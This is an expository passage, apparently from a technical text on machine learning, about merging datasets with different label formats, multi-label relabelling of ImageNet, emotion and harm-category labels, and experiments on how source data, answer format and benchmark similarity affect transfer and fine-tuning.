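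A developer can avoid merging labels by giving each dataset its own output layer. Zhou, Koltun and Krähenbühl did this in *Simple Multi-dataset Detection* (2021) with object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They trained on COCO, Objects365 and OpenImages. The datasets shared the whole network except its final classification layer, and each had its own training loss. OpenImages needed a separate loss because a car in it should be labelled both "vehicle" and "car", which doesn't work with a loss that assumes one label per object. A suitable loss raised the OpenImages score from 60.0 to 62.7 without lowering the scores on the other two datasets.

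After long training, the shared detector scored 45.5 on COCO, measured in mAP adjusted for how well the boxes fit, against 42.5 for a detector trained on COCO alone. On each of the two larger datasets, it scored within 0.3 points of a detector trained on that dataset alone. Because its output layers are separate, however, it reports a COCO person and an Objects365 person as different classes, and its user has to know which dataset's label list applies to a new photograph.

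Zhou and colleagues then used a program to build a common label list from the detector's behaviour. If the detector gives two classes from different datasets similar scores on the same objects, averaging those scores does little harm, so the program can merge the classes. It reduced 945 classes to 701, merging "cow" with "cattle" but keeping three separate classes for "oven", because a COCO oven includes the cooktop, an OpenImages oven includes the control panel and an Objects365 oven is only the front door. Matching classes by name would have hidden this label-definition mismatch, which is part of λ in the theory above.

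A detector retrained on the common list scored within 0.2 points of the one with separate layers on all three datasets, and its user no longer needed to know which dataset an image came from. The choice between two careful lists mattered little in a shorter trial, where the learned list averaged 41.9 and one designed by an expert averaged 41.6. The method doesn't capture when one class includes another, so a COCO "person" and an OpenImages "boy" remain unrelated classes.

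Bevandić and colleagues preserve those relations by splitting overlapping labels into smaller pieces. Their list has separate classes for trucks and pickups, and a VIPER "truck" may be either. The model adds its probabilities for the two pieces to get the probability of the VIPER label, so it can train on VIPER images without relabelling. When they trained on Vistas and WildDash 2, another street-scene dataset, this method scored 44.4 on Vistas and 56.2 on WildDash 2, against 42.2 and 55.0 for separate output layers. The scores measure how far the model's regions overlap with the annotators'. With either method, joining the datasets improved results on WildDash 2 but lowered them on Vistas, where a model of the same design trained on Vistas alone scored 46.4.

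The splitting fails if no dataset separates two pieces. Suppose one dataset's "bicycle" includes the rider and another's "person" includes both riders and pedestrians. A model can satisfy both sets of labels by predicting "rider" every time, in which case it never learns to recognise a bicycle or a pedestrian. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) continues work on this problem by proposing to transfer labels between object-detection datasets to make them consistent.

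### Treating missing labels as unknown

The remaining method combines the lists and admits that each dataset leaves some questions open. Suppose one hotel dataset has labels for noise and price and another has labels for staff and cleanliness. In the combined list of four, a review from the first dataset has a known answer for noise and price and an unknown one for the other two. The training loss for a review is then

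loss = −(1/L) × [sum of log fᵢ over labels marked "yes" + sum of log(1 − fᵢ) over labels marked "no"]

where L is the number of labels and fᵢ is the model's probability for label i. This is *masked binary cross-entropy*. Unknown labels add nothing, so the model pays no penalty for any answer to them.

Suppose the review mentions noise but not price, and the model gives probabilities of 0.9 for noise, 0.2 for price, 0.7 for staff and 0.1 for cleanliness. The masked loss is 0.08. Counting the two unknown labels, staff and cleanliness, as "no" would raise it to 0.41. Nearly all of the increase would come from penalising the model's answer about staff, which may well be right. When Zhou and colleagues retrained their detector, they likewise penalised it only on classes that the source dataset annotates.

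Masking needs some confirmed "no" answers. When items have several labels but annotators record only one, without ruling out the rest, the dataset has one "yes" per item and no confirmed "no". A model can then reduce the masked loss to zero by answering "yes" to everything, as Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*. The usual alternative is to assume that every unrecorded label is absent. COCO has 80 categories and, according to *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026), an average of 2.9 labels per image. If annotators kept one label per image, the assumption would be wrong for about 1.9 of the other 79 categories on average, or 2.4%.

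Cole and colleagues measured how much those errors hurt model performance. They took fully labelled image datasets, kept one random true label for each training image, trained models on these reduced labels, and tested them on complete labels. The table gives the mAP for three of their four datasets. CUB is a set of bird photographs with 312 possible attributes.

| Dataset | True labels per image | Trained on all labels | One label, others assumed absent | Best one-label method |
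|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC 2012 | 1.4 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| COCO | 2.9 | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| CUB | over 30 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 20.3 |

The drop in score grows with the number of labels that the single-label format hides, although the datasets also differ in other ways. On COCO, the 2.4% of assumed absences that were wrong caused much of the drop. A model given one true label and a complete, correct list of absent ones scored 70.5, 6.4 points more than the model that assumed absence. A model trained with a masked loss on one confirmed "yes" and one confirmed "no" per image scored only 59.7. Assuming absence worked better than this because the assumption was nearly always right and gave the model far more to learn from.

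The better one-label methods limit the damage from false "no" answers. Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. Another method estimates the missing labels during training and keeps the average number of "yes" labels per image close to a known figure. Cole and colleagues took that figure from the complete annotations and also used fully labelled images to choose their settings, so a developer with only single labels would probably do somewhat worse. They also chose at random which label to keep for each image, whereas real annotators may prefer to label large or familiar objects.

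Verelst and colleagues later trained a network on single labels that scored 72.1 on COCO, compared with 79.3 for the same network trained on complete labels. Their method keeps a running average of the model's own predictions and stops penalising labels that the average suggests are present. Counting those labels as true, instead of just not penalising them, lowered the score on their validation images from 72.5 to 66.0.

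Researchers still use this set-up for comparison. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) compares its method, which uses no training labels, with methods trained on one random label per image. *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships* varies the share of known labels in the training set from 10% to 90%.

### ImageNet with several labels per image

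ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories, with one label per image. Its makers searched the web for images of each category and asked people whether each image contained the object. The label therefore often reflects the search term rather than the most prominent object.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set. They kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it. For each task covering the other 24,889 images, five human raters saw the models' suggestions and could accept any number of them. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they dropped the 3,163 images with no label. They named the new labels ReaL and scored models by top-1 hit rate. Hamming loss would have been useless here, since a model that predicted no labels for any image would have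 a loss of about 0.12%.

The new format shrank some differences between models. Noisy Student, then one of the most accurate classifiers, led another classifier, BiT-L, by 0.8 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on the new ReaL labels. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Beyer and colleagues traced part of this to the labelling habits illustrated by the hotel example. They calculated how often a model would match the original label if it chose at random among the correct ones, as with the 78% above. For "desktop computer" the figure is about 30%, because most of those pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Noisy Student matched the original label 71% of the time. It had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to record, which raises its score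 on the single-label benchmark but doesn't help it identify what is in a picture.

Single labels also cause problems in training. Developers usually train on random crops of each image, and a crop may show a different object from the one in the label. Yun and colleagues used a strong classifier to relabel the whole training set, giving several labels to each region of an image. On the original single-label validation set, ResNet-50 scored 77.5% when trained on the original labels and 78.9% when trained on the new ones. Several labels for the whole image gave 78.5%, and a single label for each region gave 78.4%. One machine-made label per image brought no gain, so the improvement came from the format and not from the classifier's choice of labels. Multi-label training can therefore help a model even on a single-label benchmark.

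Beyer and colleagues got a similar benefit without adding labels. They gave each category its own yes-or-no loss and removed the roughly one-tenth of training images whose labels didn't match a strong model's predictions. With these changes and ten times as much training, ResNet-50 rose from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on ReaL. Longer training without the changes lowered the ReaL score.

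Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, automatically labelled the ImageNet training set with several labels per image. A summary on Papernotes reports gains of up to 2.0 points in ReaL accuracy and up to 4.2 points in mAP after transfer to COCO.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the validation set again, this time with trained annotators who also drew boxes around the objects. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label and 3.8% had none. Earlier relabelling efforts had put the multi-label share between 11% and 21.6%. The results depend heavily on the instructions annotators receive. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they changed the rule to objects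 that stand out.

The same problem affects comparisons between test sets. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that about 16% of images in ImageNet had multiple labels, compared with 48% in ImageNetV2, a later test set built to imitate it. An earlier study of 1,000 sampled images had found 30.0% and 34.4%. If the 2024 figures are right, some of the accuracy that models lose between the two sets may come from the single-label format rather than from harder images.

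The 2026 labels also changed how the models ranked. The table below gives top-1 accuracy under three ways of scoring. The first two use the same 48,114 images. The third uses crops that each contain exactly one annotated object, which Volkov and colleagues made to restore a strict single-label test.

| Model | Original labels | New labels, any valid answer counts | Crops with one object |
|---|---|---|---|
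| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 77.8 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 76.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7 | 89.0 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 65.8 |

EVA-02 and EffNetV2 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's training labels. SigLIP2-g learned from images paired with text, and Gemma 4 is a general model that handles both images and text. SigLIP2-g overtakes EffNetV2 on the new labels and EVA-02 on the crops. GPT-5.4, which was not in the crop test, gained 5.1 points from the new labels, while EVA-02 gained 0.05. We would expect this pattern if the ImageNet-trained models had learned how the old labels tended to be assigned.

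GPT-5.4's accuracy is 72.5% with the old labels and 77.6% with the new ones. The new labels correct mistakes, but they also make the test easier by accepting several answers for a third of the images, so the rise doesn't show that the model improved or that the old labels understated its accuracy by five points. Volkov and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the new accuracies with a decade of single-label results. The crops are also an imperfect substitute, since they remove background that the ImageNet-trained models rely on.

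### Emotion labels in different formats

Emotion datasets differ in which emotions they include and how they format labels. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, has 27 emotions and a neutral label, and a comment can have several labels. A dataset from the SemEval 2018 competition labels tweets with any of 11 emotions. Others group anger, hate, contempt and disgust under a single label. A developer could map all of these labels to positive and negative, but "surprise" doesn't belong to either category.

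In *Using Emotion Embeddings to Transfer Knowledge Between Emotions, Languages, and Annotation Formats*, Chochlakis, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) avoid a fixed list of labels by giving the model the emotion names along with the tweet. The model forms a vector, a list of numbers, for each name, and the same small network turns any such vector into a probability. For a group of emotions, the model first averages its members' vectors, so the developer can switch from single emotions to groups without retraining.

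Researchers trained a model on the SemEval tweets in English, Spanish and Arabic, then tested it on French election tweets labelled with ten groups of emotions. On one French dataset, it scored close to models trained on that dataset. On a second, it beat random guessing, but training on the dataset itself brought large improvements. The language, the emotions and the label format all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change lowered the scores.

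A separate test shows that a label's name conveys only part of its meaning. Chochlakis and colleagues removed one emotion at a time from the SemEval training data and tested whether the model could still recognise it. F1 fell from 86.0 to 57.8 for joy, from 78.6 to 42.5 for anger and from 40.5 to 11.7 for pessimism.

The two French datasets also show how label frequency affects scores. They cover the same election and use the same ten groups, but different people collected and annotated them. Admiration appears in 14.4% of the tweets in the first and 1.1% in the second. The two catch-all groups, "other positive" and "other negative", supply 27% of all labels in the first dataset and 69% in the second. Micro-F1 on the second dataset therefore depends mostly on the catch-all groups, while macro-F1 gives them a fifth of the weight in both. A model's micro-F1 could differ a great deal between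 the two datasets for this reason alone.

### Lists of harm categories

Developers of safety filters also choose between single-label and multi-label formats. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers for training and testing such filters, has 14 categories of harm, and an answer can belong to any number of them. An answer in none of them counts as safe. Other datasets give each item one category, or only mark it as harmful or not.

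Converting BeaverTails to a yes-or-no format changes which errors matter. A filter that mistakes a privacy violation for hate speech makes an error in the 14-category format, but its answer counts as correct in the yes-or-no format. False alarms add up, because the combined filter flags an answer whenever any of the 14 detectors does. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently of the others, the combined filter flags 13% of them, so thresholds that look strict for each category can be far too loose for the yes-or-no test.

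Converting yes-or-no labels into labels for 14 categories of harm requires assumptions. A "no" implies 14 "no" answers only if the annotators were looking for all 14 kinds of harm. If they were asked only about insults, they would label a polite recipe for a poison "no". A "yes" implies only that at least one category applies. A developer can still train on a "yes". If the model's category probabilities, f₁ to f₁₄, are treated as independent, the probability that at least one category applies is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f₁₄), and the loss is minus the logarithm of that. But the model can lower this loss by raising any one of the 14 probabilities, so it can't learn from these items which category is correct.

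A dataset with one category per item resembles the case Cole and colleagues studied. An answer labelled as violence may also encourage a crime, and treating the other 13 categories as absent would train the filter to miss that. Treating them as unknown is safer, as long as the filter still gets negative examples. If those all come from a second dataset of harmless conversations, the filter may learn to tell the datasets apart by style instead of recognising harm.

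If a filter trained on BeaverTails correctly reported both violence and crime, it would lose precision on the one-category test, just as the hotel model did when it found all 150 topics. Its hit rate would depend on which of the two harms the annotators recorded. All three kinds of dataset can supply a yes-or-no result, but no other result is common to them, and this one is comparable only if their annotators meant the same thing by "harmful".

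## Controlled experiments on dataset size, task and answer format

Adding source data shrinks only the sampling term in the bound on target error. Each addition should therefore help less than the one before, and a badly matched dataset may do harm at any size. Researchers test these predictions by training copies of one model on different source datasets and comparing them on the same targets. Because the model and the tests stay fixed, any difference in scores comes from the source data or from chance variation between training runs.

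### Early experiments with images and text

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) varied the number of images and the number of classes separately, since a fixed number of images can be divided into many small classes or a few large ones. They also compared broad classes with narrow ones. They trained networks on each subset and measured transfer to other standard vision tasks, and found that most of these changes made little difference.

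Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, ran a similar experiment with text. They fine-tuned each of three pretrained language models on one large labelled dataset, then on a target task. The targets were the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In two of the four source datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is called entailment. In the third, QQP, it is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The researchers made the fourth from 600,000 sentences, half of which they had spoiled by swapping words.

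The table gives results for BERT, the strongest of the three models, on three targets. RTE is a small entailment dataset, CoLA is for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST is for judging whether a film review is positive.

| First trained on | RTE (2,500 training examples) | CoLA (8,500) | SST (67,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 62.1 | 92.5 |
| MNLI | 83.4 | 59.8 | 93.2 |
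| SNLI | 80.1 | 57.0 | 92.7 |
| QQP | 74.7 | 56.8 | 93.1 |
| Spoiled sentences | 59.6 | 52.4 | 92.1 |

The largest gain, 13.4 points, came from training on a large entailment dataset before a small one. All four source datasets lowered the CoLA score, and the spoiled sentences lowered it most, although spotting them looks like good practice for judging grammar. Training on the same sentences raised the CoLA score of ELMo, the weakest of the three models, from 15.6 to 27.3, so the value of a source dataset depends partly on what the model can already do.

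*Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on a larger scale with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with better pretraining. The study paired each of 11 source datasets with each of 10 targets and ran every pair three times. The average score rose in only 43 of the 110 pairs. The table shows seven of the sources.

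| Source dataset | Task | Training examples | Average change over ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| Cosmos QA | causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG | grammatical tagging | 38,015 | −9.9 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| QQP | matching questions | 363,846 | −7.1 |
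| MNLI | entailment | 392,702 | +0.7 |

Three of the four sources about everyday reasoning raised target scores on average, but SocialIQA, which closely resembles CommonsenseQA, lowered them sharply. Some of the largest losses come from runs in which a model trained on SocialIQA or QQP then learned so little from the target data that it did no better than chance. An average of three runs includes such failures, but Phang and colleagues trained 20 versions for each small target and reported only the best, which leaves them out. This difference may partly explain why QQP raised the RTE score by 4.7 points in the first study and lowered it by 2.4 in the second.

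Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that the harmful sources made RoBERTa forget some of its pretraining. Target scores correlated with the model's ability to spot altered sentences, a task close to RoBERTa's pretraining task. Small differences in these experiments mean little, because training on CommonsenseQA twice in succession lowered the model's score on CommonsenseQA itself by 1.6 points.

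Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. MNLI raised the RTE score by 13.4 points for BERT but by only 3.1 for RoBERTa, which scored 83.5 without it. RoBERTa's pretraining had apparently supplied most of what BERT gained from MNLI. Experimental design also changed as models grew. BERT and RoBERTa needed training on each target task, but current models can attempt a new test from its instructions alone, so researchers often fine-tune them on a source dataset and then test them without any target training.

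### The effect of source size

The value of source data depends heavily on how much target data the developer has. Phang and colleagues showed this by limiting the number of target examples. The table shows BERT's score on MNLI with and without earlier training on SNLI, a dataset for the same task with sentences from image captions.

| MNLI training examples | MNLI only | SNLI first |
|---|---|---|
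| 1,000 | 69.7 | 78.6 |
| 5,000 | 77.1 | 80.6 |
| 393,000 | 86.2 | 86.1 |

This fits Ben-David and colleagues' result that source data stops helping above some number of target examples. But a source can lower scores even when target data is scarce. With only 1,000 CoLA examples, training on MNLI beforehand lowered the score from 54.0 to 44.0.

A larger source dataset does not always help more. In the second table above, the smallest source helped more than MNLI, which is 40 times larger. The two datasets also differ in task, so Pruksachatkun and colleagues varied the amount of data taken from five of the sources and found no substantial, consistent effect on target performance.

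Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, reached the same conclusion with much larger models. They fine-tuned 12 language models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets of instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, producing over 1,000 fine-tuned models. Most runs used 1,000 examples. They also trained three of the models on 20,000 examples, which did not consistently improve accuracy.

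More source data can widen the gap between scores on matched and unmatched tests. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to choose from lists of options. In about half of their first training collection, the model reads a customer's message and picks the customer's request from a list. They trained the larger model on either 3,000 examples from this collection or all 95,461. Banking77 is a similar test with 77 kinds of request to a bank, while JevBench is a broad test of 231 decisions.

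| Training examples | Banking77 | JevBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 81.4 |
| 3,000 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
| 95,461 | 76.7 | 74.9 |

The first 3,000 examples produced nearly three-quarters of the gain on Banking77. The other 92,000 added 2.1 points there and lowered the JevBench score by a further 2.6. The longer run also involved about 30 times as many model updates, so the harm may come from prolonged training as well as from the number of examples. The model's error on new examples similar to its training data fell throughout, so a developer who watched only that figure would have seen steady improvement.

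These results concern fine-tuning, where the model already has most of its knowledge. If a few thousand examples produce most of the improvement, they are probably teaching the model how to use that knowledge on a particular kind of test.

### Learning a format and learning a skill

A model that can tell which hotel reviews complain about noise will still score zero if it answers in a paragraph when the scoring program accepts only a single letter. Training it on a hundred examples in the right format might raise its score to 90% without teaching it anything about hotels. "Format" here includes both the form of the answer, such as a letter or a full sentence, and behavior that suits a test, such as always choosing exactly one option.

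Researchers can separate the effect of format from skill in several ways. They can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers, so that it never loses marks for an invalid reply. They can fine-tune every model on the target's training split, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that all of them have been trained on the format. They can train a model on unrelated content in the same format and see how much of the gain remains. They can also change the test's format, for instance by reordering the options, since a gain that survives the change is more likely to reflect skill.

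The early experiments used the second method. Phang and colleagues and Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained every model on the target after the source, so a model without source training also learned the target's format. The 13.4-point gain on RTE from training on MNLI first is therefore probably not due to format alone, although RTE's 2,500 examples may have been too few for BERT to learn both the task's format and its content. Harada and colleagues tested their models without any target training, so their gains can come from both format and content.

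Li and Wagle used the first method, giving the model a numbered list of options and comparing the probabilities of the numbers. The table shows the range of changes after training on three mixtures, all of which included customers' requests.

| Test | 0.6B model before | Change | 4B model before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 22.2 | +37.1 to +41.8 | 69.0 | +4.9 to +7.7 |
| MMLU | 46.8 | −1.6 to +1.1 | 77.1 | −4.0 to +0.8 |
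| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.0 | −1.0 to 0.0 | 41.3 | +0.4 to +1.0 |

They conclude that fine-tuning aligns the model's output format and its ability to discriminate between candidates, but doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks. The flat scores on MMLU and TriviaQA support the claim about knowledge. The small model gained far more on Banking77 because it started from a much lower score, while the large one could already do most of the task.

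However, learning to give answers in a valid format explains little of the small model's gain. Its score before training came from comparing only valid answers, so invalid ones could not have lowered it. When the researchers let the same model write out its answer, it scored almost the same, 21.9%. It was already producing option numbers, but usually the wrong ones, so the training must have improved its choice among them.

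That improvement could mean that the model got better at understanding what customers want, or at finding the right entry in a long numbered list. The training data contained lists of 27, 60 and 151 requests, so it offered practice in both skills. A version of Banking77 with only four options per message would help separate them. If the small model did well on that version even before training, its main difficulty was the long list.

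An experiment with pictures gives cleaner evidence of format learning. Li and Wagle also tested the 4B model on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. MMBench counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right under every rotation of the options. Fine-tuning on text alone, which left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, raised its score from 82.4% to between 84.1% and 85.3%. In the best case, the model gained 57 questions, 52 of which it had already answered correctly under some rotations. It had mostly learned to be less influenced by the order of the options, which the researchers had shuffled during training.

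Fine-tuning can also bias a model's answers in ways that lower its score. JevBench has 74 yes-or-no questions, and the right answer to 35 of them is "yes". The original 4B model answered "yes" 36 times. After training on the full first collection, which contains no yes-or-no questions, it answered "yes" 49 times. The right answer was "no" in 10 of its 11 new errors on these questions. The model also became less likely to choose options such as "None of these", which was the right answer in only 250 of the 95,461 training examples. Training on a mixture of 9,000 examples with more varied formats brought the JevBench score back to the original 81.4%.

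The length of the training examples had a similar effect. After training on 30,000 mostly short examples, the model correctly answered 17 of JevBench's 37 longest items, down from 21. With a mixture that included long documents, it correctly answered 22. Li and Wagle chose some of these additions after studying the model's errors on JevBench, so they call the fine-tuning results exploratory. Their JevBench scores therefore partly reflect training on the test task.

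The original 4B model also had abilities that its immediate answers didn't show. When Li and Wagle let it write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before choosing, it scored 94.8% on JevBench, while their best fine-tuned version without such reasoning scored 84.0%.

### Transfer across tasks and languages

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, measured transfer between four multiple-choice benchmarks, each in 11 languages. They used nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. In each run they fine-tuned a model on one benchmark in one language, with at most 270 training examples, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the model on all 44 combinations of benchmark and language. No training question appeared among the test questions, even in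 translation.

Training on the same benchmark in another language raised scores by 1.25 points on average and lowered them by a point or more in 7.1% of cases. Training on a different benchmark in the same language raised them by 0.81 points on average and caused losses of that size in 11.4% of cases. Most of the apparent advantage of using the same benchmark comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it rose by 3.91 points when the model trained on it in another language, compared with an average of 0.36 points for the other three benchmarks.

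The training signal for TruthfulQA also came from the full text of the question and the answer, whereas for the other benchmarks it came only from the letter of the right option. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of TruthfulQA's strength as a source. Their comparison of source datasets therefore does not fully separate the effect of the dataset from that of the answer format.

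The next table gives the average change in points when source and target share a language but not a benchmark. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Trained on | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +2.55 | – | +0.36 | −0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | +3.09 | +0.24 | – | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | +2.71 | +1.24 | −0.43 | – |
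| Global-MMLU | – | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 |

Training on any of the other three benchmarks improved Global-MMLU scores by about the same amount, while training on Global-MMLU had almost no effect on scores for the others. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that Global-MMLU benefits from knowledge and reasoning patterns learned on the other tasks, but a general effect on how the models answer test questions seems more likely. A few hundred questions about science, misconceptions or everyday events can hardly teach a model much law or medicine, and three such different sources would be unlikely to teach the same amount of it.

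The TruthfulQA training examples had no option letters, so practice with option letters can't fully explain that effect. Similarity to the target benchmark doesn't explain it either, because training on Global-MMLU's own questions in another language raised Global-MMLU scores by only 0.69 points, and lowered them by a point or more in 21.5% of cases. That training set was somewhat smaller, at 193 examples, but this is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in gains.

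Models with at least 7 billion parameters gained slightly more from a matched task in another language (1.54 points) than those with 1.5 billion or fewer (1.00 points). Li and Wagle's results on Banking77 show the opposite pattern, but the two experiments concern different things. A small model has more to gain from training on a task it can barely do, while a large one may be better at applying what it learns in one language to another.

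In a smaller trial, quadrupling the number of parameters added by LoRA from the main setting raised both the average gain, from 0.82 to 0.92 points, and the share of harmful cases, from 7.7% to 18.8%. Which targets benefited most from a given source also depended on the model. Rankings from different models were almost unrelated, with median correlations between 0.03 and 0.13, so a developer takes a considerable risk by picking a source dataset because it worked for another model.

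### Similarity to the test in fine-tuning data

Harada and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between how close a training dataset was in meaning to a test and the average gain, although developers often assume that the best training data are those most like the test. They measured closeness with a standard measure called BERTScore. The correlation was 0.112, which, taken at face value, means closeness explained about 1% of the variation in gains. The experiment can't rule out a somewhat stronger link. Even if all 120 pairs of the ten training datasets and twelve tests were independent, a true correlation of almost 0.3 would be compatible with the result.

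*Perplexity*, a measure of how badly the original model predicts a text, was a better predictor. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains. With only ten datasets, however, another property may explain this correlation. For example, language models wrote the answers in UltraChat, CodeAlpaca and OpenMathInstruct, and such answers may be both easy to predict and well suited to current tests.

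FLAN, the collection of older language datasets that also appears in Olmo 3's recipe, lowered scores on most tests, with Natural Questions the exception. Scores fell even though Harada and colleagues' version included training examples from two of the benchmarks they tested on, Natural Questions and BoolQ. The format may explain the decline. Examples in the part of FLAN that covers factual knowledge averaged 22 words, compared with 122 in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that helped on most tests. A model that has learned to reply in a few words will do badly on a mathematics problem that takes several steps.

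Topic still mattered in the same experiments. Mathematics datasets gave their largest gains on mathematics tests, and the code dataset Magicoder improved coding scores and several others. A single measure of closeness in meaning did not capture this.

### Choosing pretraining text to resemble benchmarks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that similarity had a large effect in an experiment at an earlier stage of training. The researchers converted 10 million web documents and examples from benchmarks' training splits into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They ranked the documents by their closeness to each benchmark example and based each document's score on its best rank for any example. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise documents in the top tenth, ran it on the whole collection, and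 kept the 10% of the text that it rated highest.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the selected text, using 140 billion tokens for each. One group of models trained on text chosen to resemble a single benchmark, and another model trained on text chosen to resemble ten. The table shows some of the results.

| Text chosen to resemble | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
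|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

On nine of the ten benchmarks, the best model was the one trained on text resembling that benchmark. On the tenth, it came second by 0.2 points. However, these models were narrow, and the one aimed at HellaSwag did little better than guessing on MMLU. Five of the ten single-benchmark models had a lower average score than a model trained on unfiltered text, which averaged 56.0.

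The researchers then chose text to resemble 39 other benchmarks, none of which overlapped with the ten. The resulting model averaged 60.9 on the ten, almost five points more than the model trained on unfiltered text. Using five benchmarks instead of one to choose the text brought no improvement, but adding more after that did. Variety among the benchmarks seems to matter, perhaps because text that resembles many of them is useful for most purposes.

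Aiming at the ten standard benchmarks lowered scores on other benchmarks, even though the ten cover a wide range of abilities. In a longer trial with 1.4 trillion tokens, the model aimed at the ten averaged 66.5 on them, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used quality filter. On the other 39 benchmarks, it averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. Ranking the two models by the ten standard scores alone would put them in the wrong order for most other uses. DCLM-Baseline is not a neutral comparison, because its developers chose the examples that define "quality" by checking how candidates affected benchmark scores.

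The gains did not depend on test items. Choosing text to resemble the benchmarks' test splits instead of their training splits changed the average score from 62.3 to 62.4. Small training runs did best with the 3% of the text that most resembled the benchmarks, while the researchers estimate that about 30% is best for runs with 1,000 times as much computing power. Text that closely resembles a benchmark is limited, and larger runs apparently gain more from variety.

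### Whether the results on similarity conflict

Similarity hardly predicted gains in one experiment but shaped the model's abilities in the other. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things.

Harada and colleagues used one number to measure how close a whole dataset was to a whole test. In the pretraining experiment, researchers compared each document with individual benchmark examples and favored documents that closely matched any one of them. The score fell from 62.2 to 59.5 when they compared documents with the average of each benchmark instead, and to 58.3 when they used a single average for all the benchmarks. Much of the useful information was therefore in the individual examples, and a coarse measure discards it.

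The studies also made different comparisons: the pretraining researchers asked which text was best for a given benchmark, whereas Harada and colleagues pooled results from all their tests. Suppose a mathematics dataset raises scores by 3 points on a mathematics test and 10 on an instruction-following test, while a dataset of general instructions raises them by 1 and 12. The more similar dataset is 2 points better on each test, but the correlation between similarity and gain across all four results is only 0.22, because the instruction-following test is easier to improve with any data. Tests often differ in this way. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, the target accounted for 41% of the variation in transfer and the source for only 10%.

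The effect of training data also depends on the training stage. Pretraining text supplies most of a model's knowledge, so text about the subjects of a test can raise the score a great deal. A thousand fine-tuning examples supply little knowledge, whatever their subject. The effects of pretraining data may also weaken after fine-tuning. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models on nine mixtures of text, fine-tuned them all on the same instructions, and tested them on 20 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation between the before and after scores was 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for models with 1 billion. For some benchmarks, the correlation was negative in the smaller models. With only nine mixtures, the correlation for any one benchmark is very uncertain, but a developer can't assume that the best pretraining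 mixture for a test will still be the best after fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues also found that in the smaller models, a mixture that improved one benchmark tended to worsen another of the same type, whereas in the larger models related benchmarks tended to improve together. How narrow the gains are from targeting one benchmark may therefore depend on model size, although they were still clearly narrow in the 7-billion-parameter models in the pretraining experiment.

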